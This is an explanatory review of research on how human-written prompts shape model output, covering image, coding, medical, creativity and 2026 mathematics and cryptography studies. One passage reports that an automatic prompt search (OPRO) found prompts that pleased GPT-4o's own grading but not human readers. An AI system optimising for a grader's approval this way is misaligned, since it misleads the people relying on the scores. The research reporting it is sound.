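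A multiple-choice benchmark question defines success, so the rest of the prompt can affect only how well the model finds the answer. Someone who asks for open-ended work, such as a research plan or a piece of software, has to decide what to ask for, how ambitious the goal should be and when the model may stop. Two people with the same general aim may therefore set the model different tasks, and experiments that hold the question fixed can't measure how much that matters.

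## Experiments with people who write the prompts

To find out how much prompt quality matters, researchers have to let people write their own prompts. People can go wrong in ways that a template cannot, such as by leaving out something the model needs or not noticing that an answer needs a follow-up question. The effect of prompt quality is hard to isolate, because people who write better prompts usually differ in other ways too.

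### Describing a picture to an image model

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, separated the effect of a better model from the effect of the prompts people write for it. In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 people online and kept the 1,893 who finished the task properly. Each person had 25 minutes to reproduce one of 15 target pictures using an image generator, and had to write at least ten prompts. Participants earned $4, plus another $8 if their best image ranked in the top 20%.

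The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three generators, without saying which. These were OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, and DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting every prompt first. The generators did not retain earlier prompts or images, so each prompt had to be complete. To score a prompt, Jahani and colleagues generated ten images from it and averaged their similarity to the target. They measured similarity with CLIP, a network that gives similar pictures similar vectors.

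People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2. To find out why, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3. Let $Q(m, p)$ be the average similarity that model $m$ achieves with prompts $p$, and let $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the prompts written by the two groups. The total gain splits into two parts:

$$Q(\text{D3}, p_3) - Q(\text{D2}, p_2) = \underbrace{Q(\text{D3}, p_2) - Q(\text{D2}, p_2)}_{\text{model: } 51\%} + \underbrace{Q(\text{D3}, p_3) - Q(\text{D3}, p_2)}_{\text{prompts: } 49\%}.$$

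About half of the gain therefore came from people changing how they wrote. MIT Sloan's *Study*, an article with comments from two of the researchers, reports that the DALL-E 3 group wrote prompts that were 24% longer and contained more descriptive words. They hadn't been told to do this and learned it by trial and error.

The 49% depends on the order of the comparison because it measures what the new prompts add on the new model. If the same prompts added nothing on DALL-E 2, changing the prompts first and the model second would make the whole gain appear to come from the model. It is safer to conclude that the better model and better prompts together improved results much more than the better model did with the old prompts.

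Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple theory of who gains from a better model. Let $\theta$ be the model's capacity, $s$ the user's skill, $x$ the effort spent on prompts and $k$ the cost of each unit of effort. Quality is $1 - e^{-\theta s x}$, and a user who weighs quality against effort ends up with

$$Q^* = 1 - \frac{k}{\theta s}.$$

If $k = 0.1$ and the model's capacity doubles from 0.5 to 1, output quality rises from 0.6 to 0.8 for a user with skill 0.5 and from 0.8 to 0.9 for a user with skill 1, so the gap between them halves. Jahani told MIT Sloan that the experiment showed the same pattern, with the weakest performers gaining most. But the formula gives this result because quality cannot exceed 1, just as a copy of a picture cannot be better than perfect. Jahani accepts that work with no single right answer may be different.

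The theory explains the longer prompts less well. Jahani and colleagues write that a more capable model encourages more effort, but the best effort in their formula, $\ln(\theta s/k)/(\theta s)$, rises with $\theta$ only while $Q^*$ is below about 63%. In the example just given, the more skilled user would cut effort from 3.2 units to 2.3.

Automatic rewriting erased 58% of the improvement from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3, so the group with rewriting kept only 42% of it. (MIT Sloan describes this as a 58% drop in performance, which would be far worse.) The true loss may be somewhat higher, because some prompts in the other DALL-E 3 group were rewritten too. OpenAI's system rewrites prompts by default, and the hidden instruction the researchers used to suppress this did not fully prevent it.

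The rewrites often added details or changed the meaning. GPT-4 had only the user's words, not the target picture, so any detail it added was a guess. Unlike the automatic searches in the previous section, it had no scores on practice questions to learn from.

### Missing information in students' programming prompts

Longer descriptions of a picture probably contain more information, but they may also be better worded. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested these two explanations separately, using 1,749 prompts from 80 students who had each taken exactly one programming course.

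Each student saw a function's name and inputs, with a few examples of what it should return, and described the function in English. An early OpenAI coding model, code-davinci-002, then wrote the program from the description without seeing the examples. If the program failed on the examples, the student could revise the description and try again.

One task was to calculate a grocery bill. A student's first description told the model to multiply each price by the quantity, add up the results and apply the sales tax. The model's program failed because the expected answer to one example was 15.44 and this arithmetic gives 15.4401. The student added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, and the next program passed.

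Experienced programming teachers divided each task into "clues", the pieces of information that describe what the program should do. The grocery bill had eight. They tracked the clues through 290 sequences of attempts. Prompts with missing clues almost always failed, and students got stuck when they reworded a prompt without adding information. One student working on the grocery bill changed "tax" to "taxes", then expanded an already clear description of the list. The student's last attempt added the instruction to multiply by quantity but still left out rounding. Many others reached the same point and succeeded once they mentioned rounding.

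To test the effect of wording, Lucchetti and colleagues replaced technical terms in 953 prompts with near-synonyms that students use, such as "whole numbers" for "integers". They gave the prompts to GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models before and after each change. Some substitutions lowered the success rate. Correcting a non-standard term rarely raised it, even though students in earlier research had named wording as a main obstacle. Students who know the right terms do tend to succeed more often, probably because they also know which details of a program they need to specify.

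The wording result comes from the stronger design because the researchers changed only the terms. They did not run a similar experiment that added or removed clues. They also chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, which makes some link between missing clues and failure almost inevitable. The rounding example avoids this problem because a program that returns 15.4401 cannot pass the test. Which clues a prompt needs also depends on the model, since a stronger one might round an amount of money without being told.

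### Members of the public asking for medical advice

Unlike the students, who could see when a program had failed, people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have no such test. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, assigned at random, and a control group used any source they liked.

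| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group. They often left symptoms out of their messages, and often didn't include a relevant condition in their answer even when a model had named it. Wording or chance may also have mattered, since two people who described a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms received opposite advice.

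The participants had the full scenario in front of them but did not pass the information on. The models working alone had an easier task, because they received a written case in which someone had already decided what was worth mentioning. The participants were also acting out an illness, and people who are actually ill might describe their symptoms in more detail or in less. All three models date from 2024. A newer model that asks about missing symptoms could narrow the gap, but users would still have to act on what it tells them.

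### Terence Tao's questions about a counterexample

A public conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT shows how an expert prompts, although it is a single case with no control group. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture was that a polynomial map that never sends two nearby points to the same place never sends two distant points to the same place either. A polynomial map here turns $n$ numbers into $n$ new ones using only addition and multiplication. The counterexample is a formula in three variables that sends three points to the same place.

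The formula is quick to check, but its success looks surprising because more than a thousand possible terms have to cancel. Tao tried to understand why they do in a conversation with ChatGPT, *Jacobian Conjecture Counterexample*, which he shared on the ChatGPT site.

Tao's finished explanation is in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog, What's new. It starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. If the two polynomials in a pair share no root, a small change cannot make their roots trade places, so nearby pairs give different products. Finally, Tao imposes two conditions on the pairs and shows that the pairs satisfying both form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space.

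*Brute intelligence*, by benn, quotes two of Tao's messages that illustrate the method. In one, Tao described a symmetry of the map. If the first variable is multiplied by $\lambda$, the second divided by $\lambda$ and the third multiplied by $\lambda^2$, the three outputs change by factors of $\lambda^{-2}$, $\lambda^{-1}$ and $\lambda$. Tao suggested that this reduces the problem to "a sort of twisted 2d jacobian", and asked whether there was a general theory and why those particular factors appear. In the other, he accepted that a five-dimensional version of the calculation comes out simply, asked why the three-dimensional version does too, and named the standard matrix operation he had expected to see. In both messages, Tao told the model what he already understood, what he could not yet explain and what sort of answer he wanted.

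Tao mostly directed the conversation. Goedecke writes in *LLMs reward expertise* that Tao made several leaps and suggestions and almost never followed the model's advice about where to go next. When an answer looked wrong, Tao said it was more complex than he had hoped. The model supplied explanations, and on his blog Tao credits a chatbot with discussing aspects of the problem and confirming several calculations. The central geometric idea may have come from neither of them, since Tao introduces it as an existing explanation that he rewrote with less algebraic geometry.

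Even with good questions, Tao did not get everything he asked for. He asked for a geometric explanation of the last step that avoided coordinates, but in the blog post he checks that step with coordinates and writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

Goedecke, a programmer, argues that he could not have got as far as Tao did with the same model, even with unlimited computing power. He thinks Tao's short, technical messages also led the model to write as it would for mathematicians. This is plausible, since Sabeti's opening lines changed GPT-3's style in much the same way, but nobody can tell from one conversation how much the tone contributed. Someone who copied Tao's tone would still not know which part of an answer to question.

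Expert questions are not always necessary. In the same week, as benn describes, the mathematician Dmitry Rybin disproved a different conjecture with ChatGPT using four messages that contained almost no mathematics. Rybin could ask the model to keep searching because he wanted a counterexample, which can be checked once it is found, whereas Tao wanted to understand a result, and only he could tell whether an explanation had succeeded.

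### How much phrasing matters by comparison

Only the student experiment changed people's wording while keeping the information the same, and it found small effects. This agrees with the template experiments, in which rewording changed some answers but rarely improved the average. There is broader evidence that the information in a prompt matters. What the prompts included or left out explains the failed grocery bills and many of the poor medical consultations, and is the most likely reason GPT-4's rewrites made results worse.

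Expertise seems to matter mainly because experts know which information to give and which answers to doubt. That would explain why the picture task required so little expertise, since everything relevant was visible in the target. Holtz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the best prompters were people who could express ideas clearly, not software engineers. None of these studies randomly gave the same problem and model to experts and novices, so the size of the effect is unknown. A direct test would be to add the missing facts to the novices' prompts and measure how much of the gap remained.

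Follow-up messages helped when they added new information. DALL-E users could compare each image with the target and describe what was wrong, while students who only reworded a failed prompt usually failed again. When a problem has a checkable answer, a model can do some of the checking itself, which may be why "continue the search" was enough for Rybin.

Most benchmark questions already contain the facts needed to answer them. A high score therefore shows what a model can do once someone has described the problem properly. In the medical study, a proper description raised the score by at least 60 percentage points.

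## Tests of creativity under different prompts

Unlike most of the tasks described so far, a request for a story or a list of ideas has no right answer or target picture to match. The prompt therefore has more influence over what the model produces, but it is harder to judge whether one output is better than another, or whether either goes beyond the model's training.

### How researchers score creativity

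Psychologists wrote many of these tests for people. In the alternate uses task, which dates from 1960, people list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. In the divergent association task, they write ten nouns with meanings as different as possible. The Torrance tests include questions such as what would happen if humans could no longer sleep. Researchers who test models also ask for poems, jokes, stories and ideas for new products.

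*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the scores from eight creativity tests into quality, novelty and diversity. Quality is how well an output does its job, such as whether a program runs. Novelty is how much an output differs from common answers, and diversity is how much a model's outputs differ from each other. A model that writes the same strange story every time has high novelty and low diversity. Across 17 models, novelty scores often had weak or negative correlations with the other scores, so a claim that a prompt makes a model "more creative" means little without a specified measure.

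Researchers usually measure diversity by turning each text into a vector, with software that gives similar texts similar vectors. They then average the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, over all pairs. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) counts two product ideas as the same if their cosine similarity is 0.8 or above. In its pool of ideas, two clothing repair kits had a similarity of 0.82, while a self-heating mug and a desk lamp had 0.36.

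Researchers first measured originality as rarity, so a use scored well if few other people in the sample had thought of it. In many studies now, a language model trained to imitate human ratings scores each idea from 1 to 5. Neither method compares the idea with the training data of the model under test. A use for a fork that no one in a sample of 150 people mentioned could still appear on dozens of craft websites. One test in *CreativityPrism* checks for overlap between a model's wording and the traceable part of its training text, but an old idea in new words would pass.

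The tests are also in the training data. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, suggest this is one reason models did more uniformly well on the alternate uses test than on the less common word-list test.

### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for uses for a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times on every model, which produced 12,000 responses. An automatic scorer rated the originality of each idea, and a response's score was the average rating of its ideas.

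They then split the score $Y$ of model $m$ with prompt $p$ on run $r$ into parts:

$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$ tends to be above or below it, and $\beta_p$ is the same for prompt $p$. The term $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ accounts for some prompts suiting some models better than others, and $\epsilon_{mpr}$ is the variation between runs of the same model with the same prompt. The table shows how much of the variance each part explains.

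| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Particular pairing of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Three prompts raised originality. One told the model that it was the most creative person, another urged it to think across fields such as art and survival, and the third told it to avoid generic ideas. Giving an example or asking for step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference, and neither did rewording, reordering or adding typos.

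The rewording result agrees with the benchmark experiments, but the persona result does not, because expert personas barely improved accuracy on science questions in those experiments. Unlike a science question, "Think of things you could do with a plastic bottle" doesn't specify what counts as a good answer, so asking for originality partly changes the task.

The percentages depend on which prompts and models the researchers chose. If they had used only the basic prompt and its minor variants, the prompt would have explained almost none of the variance in originality. The prompt explained only 4.22% of the variance in the number of ideas because none of the prompts was designed to change that number. Comparing "give me 10 ideas" with "give me 200" would have produced a far larger share.

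Such a decomposition also cannot show the limit of what a model can do. It describes how scores spread around their averages under ten prompts, so it leaves out any better prompt that nobody tried. Averaging originality over a whole response also hides the best ideas, because one brilliant idea among 150 ordinary ones would hardly change the score. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average originality, 4.06, with about 14 ideas per response, while GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 averaged more than 150 ideas.

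The decomposition shows that ranking models under a single prompt is risky. Grok 4.1 came first with the "most creative person" prompt but fell as low as eleventh with others. It also produced 66 of the responses in the top 1%, about 5.5 times as many as expected by chance. These results come from one object and one automatic scorer, which tended to give longer ideas higher marks, although Gemini 3 Pro still ranked first after adjusting for length.

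### Comparisons with people

In the 2025 study, Haase and colleagues gave 14 models both the alternate uses and the word-list tests. When the prompt asked for creative rather than practical uses, every model beat the average person on alternate uses. But only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28%) reached the top tenth of scores from 151 people.

That figure probably understates how often the models produced a very original idea. Almost every model contributed exactly 56 or 112 responses, which suggests that a "response" was a whole list of uses. The prompt asked for 100 uses per list, and the average originality of a long list is rarely extreme. Someone looking for one good idea would pick the best from the list.

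Asking for creative uses instead of practical ones raised the average from the 63rd to the 71st percentile of human scores. On the word-list test, naming the test in the prompt while keeping the rules the same raised the average from the 53rd percentile to the 60th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from the 49th to the 78th, while a small DeepSeek model fell from the 33rd to the 23rd. The name contains no advice, but it may make the model's output more like text about the test, including examples of good answers.

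These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the 0.28% is weak evidence about current ones. Gemini 3 Pro's average of 4.06 is higher than the 3.67 that Haase and colleagues reported for five objects in 2025, but the objects and prompts were different. Hou and colleagues found that frontier models led smaller open ones by about 15% on creative writing and logical tasks, but had no significant advantage on the psychologists' tests. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a broader set of creativity tests, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lead overall, but no model leads in every area. The open-weight Gemma 4 31B is ninth overall and among the top five for humour.

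### Prompts meant to improve ideas and stories

Early work at the Wharton School focused on the diversity of ideas. Meincke and colleagues used 35 prompts to ask GPT-4 for products that would sell to college students for under $50. Ideas from a class of students had an average similarity of 0.243. GPT-4's ideas ranged from 0.255 to 0.432 depending on the prompt, and the basic prompt gave 0.377. Telling the model to think like Steve Jobs lowered the similarity slightly, to 0.368, and supplying a *Harvard Business Review* article on brainstorming raised it to 0.387. The best method had the model first list 100 short ideas, then make them bolder and more different, and finally write the descriptions.

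The researchers also estimated that this method could produce about 4,700 different ideas, compared with 3,700 for the basic prompt. They did not count that many. They generated about 1,200 ideas per run and extrapolated from the number of repeats, as ecologists estimate a fish population by marking fish and catching them again. If every idea is equally likely, $N$ draws from a pool of $T$ ideas give about

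$$U = T\left(1 - e^{-N/T}\right)$$

different ones. With $N = 1{,}200$, a pool of 3,700 gives about 1,025 different ideas and a pool of 4,700 gives about 1,059. On this simple version of the model, a gap of 1,000 ideas rests on a difference of about 34, so the estimate is fragile. The similarity scores are firmer evidence that the method worked.

Elaborate prompts have a weaker record of improving the quality of ideas than of increasing their variety. In *Is Prompt Engineering the Creativity Knob for Large Language Models?* (2025), Morain and Ventura compared four methods of producing jokes, poems, six-word stories and very short fiction. Three used GPT-4o with different prompts: a basic one, a hand-written one that cast it as a Pulitzer-winning author, and one from OPRO, an automatic prompt search. The fourth method gave the basic prompt to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

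In a survey with 189 responses, average ratings of the texts were almost identical, from 3.24 to 3.33 on a five-point scale. When asked to rank the texts, people placed those from the basic prompt highest on average and those from OPRO lowest. OPRO had chosen its prompts by having GPT-4o grade the results, and GPT-4o rated OPRO's texts 0.76 points higher than people did, compared with 0.19 for the basic prompt. The search had apparently found prompts that suited GPT-4o's grading rather than readers' tastes. One of OPRO's winning prompts also supplied the story's central idea, asking for a tale told by a falling raindrop in a world where rain holds memories.

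*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts with five models on design problems such as an irrigation system or a political campaign. Some prompts took the model through methods that engineers and designers use to escape familiar ideas. Short instructions to go beyond obvious answers and include "wild" ones generally scored higher on novelty. Ideas from different models stayed similar to one another under all the prompts and leaned strongly towards digital technology. The study measured only distances between texts, so its results don't show whether the wild ideas were useful.

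### Verbalized sampling

Post-training may be one reason for the similarity. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked a model several times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three examples they print, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. Researchers call this loss of variety "mode collapse".

Zhang and colleagues trace it to the people whose preferences guide post-training. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. "Typical" here means more probable according to a model with no post-training. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that model's distribution, and the training reward includes a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for typical text, then among equally good answers the trained model's distribution becomes

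$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is how strongly training holds the model to its original distribution. Suppose three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With $\gamma = 5$, they end up at about 92%, 7% and 1%.

Verbalized sampling is a prompt that works around this:

1. Ask for five responses in one reply, each with its probability.
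2. Tell the model to sample from the full distribution or, for more unusual results, only from responses with a probability below a threshold such as 0.10.
3. Keep all five, or pick one at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities.
4. Repeat until there are enough. Thirty stories take six requests.

The reasoning is that the most typical reply to "tell me a joke" is the most typical joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set. When the prompt asked for a distribution, the stories that began "Without a goodbye" included an email from a departing friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

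In creative writing, the method's outputs were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One per request | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all the gain came from asking for five at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for questions with many right answers. When GPT-4o gave 100 answers, they covered 92.8% of the possibilities if the prompt simply asked for all of them, and 87.2% if it also asked for probabilities. Asking for probabilities seems to help with poems and stories, but it is not always what produces the gain.

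Verbalized sampling recovers some of the variety that the model had before post-training. In one family of models, poems from the purely pretrained version had a diversity of 45.4%. After training on human preferences, diversity was 10.8% with a direct request and about 30% with verbalized sampling. The method therefore closes much of a clear elicitation gap, but this result is not evidence that the recovered poems go beyond what the model learned in pretraining.

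However, post-training does not always cause the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some combinations of model and dataset produce outputs that are more varied than the target.

### Context that widens or narrows the output

Adding information to a prompt can also make ideas more unusual. In *How Context Injection Shapes Creativity in LLM-Generated Alternative Uses* (2026), Wong, Goes and colleagues gave four open-weight models a short factual passage with each request for a new use for an object. The passage was about the object, a related thing, an unrelated thing or a word drawn at random.

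One suggested use for a fork was loosening soil in a plant pot when the prompt included no passage, and plucking the strings of a virginal, an early keyboard instrument, when it included a passage about that instrument. Random passages raised the average novelty score from 69 to 85 out of 100. Passages about the object or something related raised the usefulness score most, from 72 to about 82. Only unrelated passages significantly increased the number of different categories of use.

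The same four models wrote and judged the ideas, with no human raters, so the scores may reflect the models' shared tastes. In the virginal example, some of the novelty came from a random draw from a dictionary, which supplied the surprising element that the model then connected to a fork.

Other contexts make a model's answers less varied. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, took open-ended questions from real users and sampled 50 answers to each. They then inserted one of the model's own answers into the conversation, as an earlier reply or as the user's suggestion, and sampled 50 more. The table shows the average number of different answers out of 50 on one set of questions.

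| Model | No earlier answer | After five earlier replies | After a user's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.4 | 17.8 | 42.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 | 7.9 | 28.1 |

Given the same answer five times to a question about whether people would buy a slimming pill, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated it word for word in 44 of 50 samples. Any change of wording counts as a new answer, so the high numbers in the first column overstate the variety of ideas. Answers also became less varied in programming, where the inserted solution was correct but not the only one possible.

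The Bayesian account of in-context learning would predict this, since five identical replies are strong evidence that the sixth will match. It also suggests labelling earlier answers as already used. Wong and colleagues did this when they too included earlier answers in their prompts, and the models kept producing new ones. Someone brainstorming with a model is probably safer starting a new conversation, or telling the model what not to repeat, than asking the same question again and again.

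Even a formatting rule can make the output less varied. When Haase and colleagues banned titles and colons in the plastic bottle experiment, the models repeated the same phrasings, and the share of unique ideas dropped by 5.9 percentage points.

### Whether models only recombine what they have learned

Some researchers conclude from such results that models can only rearrange what they have learned. Carichon and colleagues cite Franceschelli and Musolesi, who argue that language models recombine and extend existing knowledge but cannot redefine the space of possible ideas, because training ties them to patterns in past data. On this view, a model could extend the existing range of paintings but could not invent a style that changes what counts as a painting. Wong and colleagues cite Cropley's related argument that the way models generate text limits them to a level between everyday and professional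 creativity.

Haase and colleagues reply that recombining knowledge and adapting it to a new context is a form of creativity. This answers the charge that models are not creative, but it does not refute the claim that there are ideas they cannot produce.

The claim that language models only recombine their training data is too vague to test until someone specifies what the parts are. Every new novel recombines old words, and most recombine old plots. If the parts can be as small as words, the claim is also true of human writers and doesn't limit what models can create. It is more substantive if the parts must be whole ideas, but testing it then requires knowing which ideas were in the training data.

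What is probable also depends on the prompt, which weakens the argument from typical text. A model's most probable story may be a cliché under one prompt but not under another, as the story about the last star shows. The similarity between models in *IDEAFix* is better evidence for a limit, because it persisted across 25 prompts. But each prompt asked for a single list, without rounds of criticism and revision that might have produced more variety.

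Only the mildest of the four meanings of "beyond training", a new instance of a familiar task, clearly applies to these tests. Many outputs are probably also new combinations, since few training documents can have involved both a fork and a virginal, though nobody has checked. The tasks are certainly not new to the models, because psychologists have published tests of this kind for decades.

None of the tests can establish that an idea is new to humanity. Morain and Ventura searched online for each text and rejected any they found, which rules out some copying but not an old joke in new words. Mathematicians can compare a new proof with earlier work on the same problem, but there is no complete record of the uses people have thought of for a plastic bottle.

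## Records of mathematical and cryptographic discoveries

In 2026, AI companies announced solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems and published the prompts for some of them. The prompts range from one plain question to two pages of instructions for managing 64 copies of a model, and most contain little mathematics. It is hard to tell whether the wording of the prompts caused the successes, because the companies rarely publish comparison runs or failed attempts.

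### The cycle double cover prompt

In graph theory, a graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some of them. The cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, states that one can choose loops in a graph so that every edge lies on exactly two of them. In a cube, the outlines of the faces work because each edge borders two faces. The conjecture excludes graphs with a bridge, an edge whose removal cuts the graph apart, because no loop can cross a bridge and return.

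OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture in 2026, and the company released the full prompt as *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. The prompt begins with an exact statement of the problem, specifying, for example, that two points may have several edges between them and that a pair of parallel edges counts as a loop. It then lists results that would not count as a solution, including proofs for special kinds of graph, computer checks up to a fixed size, and reductions to another unproved conjecture. This list keeps the model from stopping after it solves an easier problem.

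The next instruction is to "assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists". It discourages the model from answering that the problem is open, and directs it to try to prove the conjecture rather than disprove it. OpenAI could not have known that this was the right approach, and if the conjecture had been false, the instruction would have had every agent searching for a proof that did not exist.

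Most of the remaining text describes how to organise up to 64 agents, which are copies of the model working at the same time under a "root" agent. The root agent must start them on very different approaches and hide the currently favoured approach from most of them. It keeps a register that groups attempts by mathematical idea, and moves some agents elsewhere when too many are in one group. If an approach is stuck on a missing step as hard as the conjecture itself, the root agent marks it as blocked until an agent proposes a new way past that step. Agents share ideas only after developing them separately. These rules address the same weakness seen in the creativity tests, where repeated requests to one model tended to produce the same few ideas.

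The prompt assigns other agents to attack every candidate proof and lists errors for them to look for, such as mistaking a closed path that repeats an edge for a proper loop, creating a bridge while simplifying the graph, or relying on a statement equivalent to the conjecture. This is the most mathematical part of the prompt. Whoever wrote it knew how proofs of this conjecture go wrong, though the list doesn't suggest a proof.

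OpenAI told the model to spend at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up". The instructions about stopping contradict each other. OpenAI told the model in one paragraph to return the strongest partial result if no proof passed the checks, and in another not to return a partial result at all. It allowed the model to search the web for standard theorems but not for a solution.

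Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American, in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, that most of the prompt is "scaffolding" to get the model to put in enough effort. That seems right, because nearly all of the prompt, apart from the definitions and the list of errors, would suit any hard conjecture. By the test proposed earlier, that material supplies a method and not part of the answer. If all 64 agents worked for the full eight hours, they would put in 512 agent-hours, more work than any encouragement could get from a single short reply.

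### Encouragement without mathematics

In two projects at Anthropic, people wrote far less. One concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros relevant to the primes lie on one vertical line. No one had proved it, but mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros do. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

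Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. The model generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and reviewed one another's work. Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself". The model did not prove the hypothesis, but it found the better bound along the way. It then had subagents look for counterexamples, download 54 papers to check that the result was new, and prove the bound again from scratch. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens.

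Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the other project. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher for protecting data with a key shared by two parties. The version in this project scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers study weakened versions with fewer rounds to judge how safe the full cipher is. An Anthropic researcher built a harness in which Claude Mythos Preview could propose and test hypotheses, then asked the model to improve on the best published analysis.

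At first the model hardly tried. Its early runs ended with messages such as "AES-128 r5/r6 is just genuinely hard", referring to the versions with five and six rounds. The researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try" and need a lot of prompting. In response, the model rewrote the harness's instructions to call for genuinely new ideas, and it soon had some for the six-round version. The researcher then asked why it was not working on seven rounds.

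Anthropic counts only three substantive prompts over the next three days. The researcher first complained that the model was still looking for simple attacks, then rejected its proposal to switch to another cipher, and finally asked for "proper research" instead of easy results. The model found the central idea three days after that last prompt. By the time it had produced about a billion tokens, it had a method 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one on seven rounds of AES. The method is still far too slow to use and does not break full AES. The project cost roughly $100,000.

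These messages contained decisions but no cryptography. The count of three leaves out the complaint that led to the new harness and the question about seven rounds. The researcher's contribution was to choose the target and refuse to let the model abandon it. Without the researcher, the model would probably have stopped at six rounds or moved to a different cipher.

A harness can also help keep agents from giving up on an idea too early. Anthropic describes a second cryptographic result, on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK, in which one agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible. Another agent kept working on it, and after exchanging messages the two eventually agreed that it worked. The human operator mostly gave advice on matters such as how to keep track of ideas.

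### How Alpöge guided the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge, who had already used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified the next day that the code proves the hypothesis. No readable version exists yet, and Alpöge says written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

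Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's description of the work. Alpöge had Claude combine two quite different ideas that appeared in a simplified "toy" problem, then guided it to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

His example is Stepanov's argument, which proves a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. The argument relies on how many times certain functions vanish at a point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude considered imitating this repeated vanishing with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand lifts. Alpöge expected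 this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

The human therefore supplied part of the mathematics, including the strategy, while the model supplied ideas that surprised an expert. This is Alpöge's own summary of a long exchange, and it doesn't establish how much each contributed. His timeline for the work runs from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks, but press reports describe months of collaboration.

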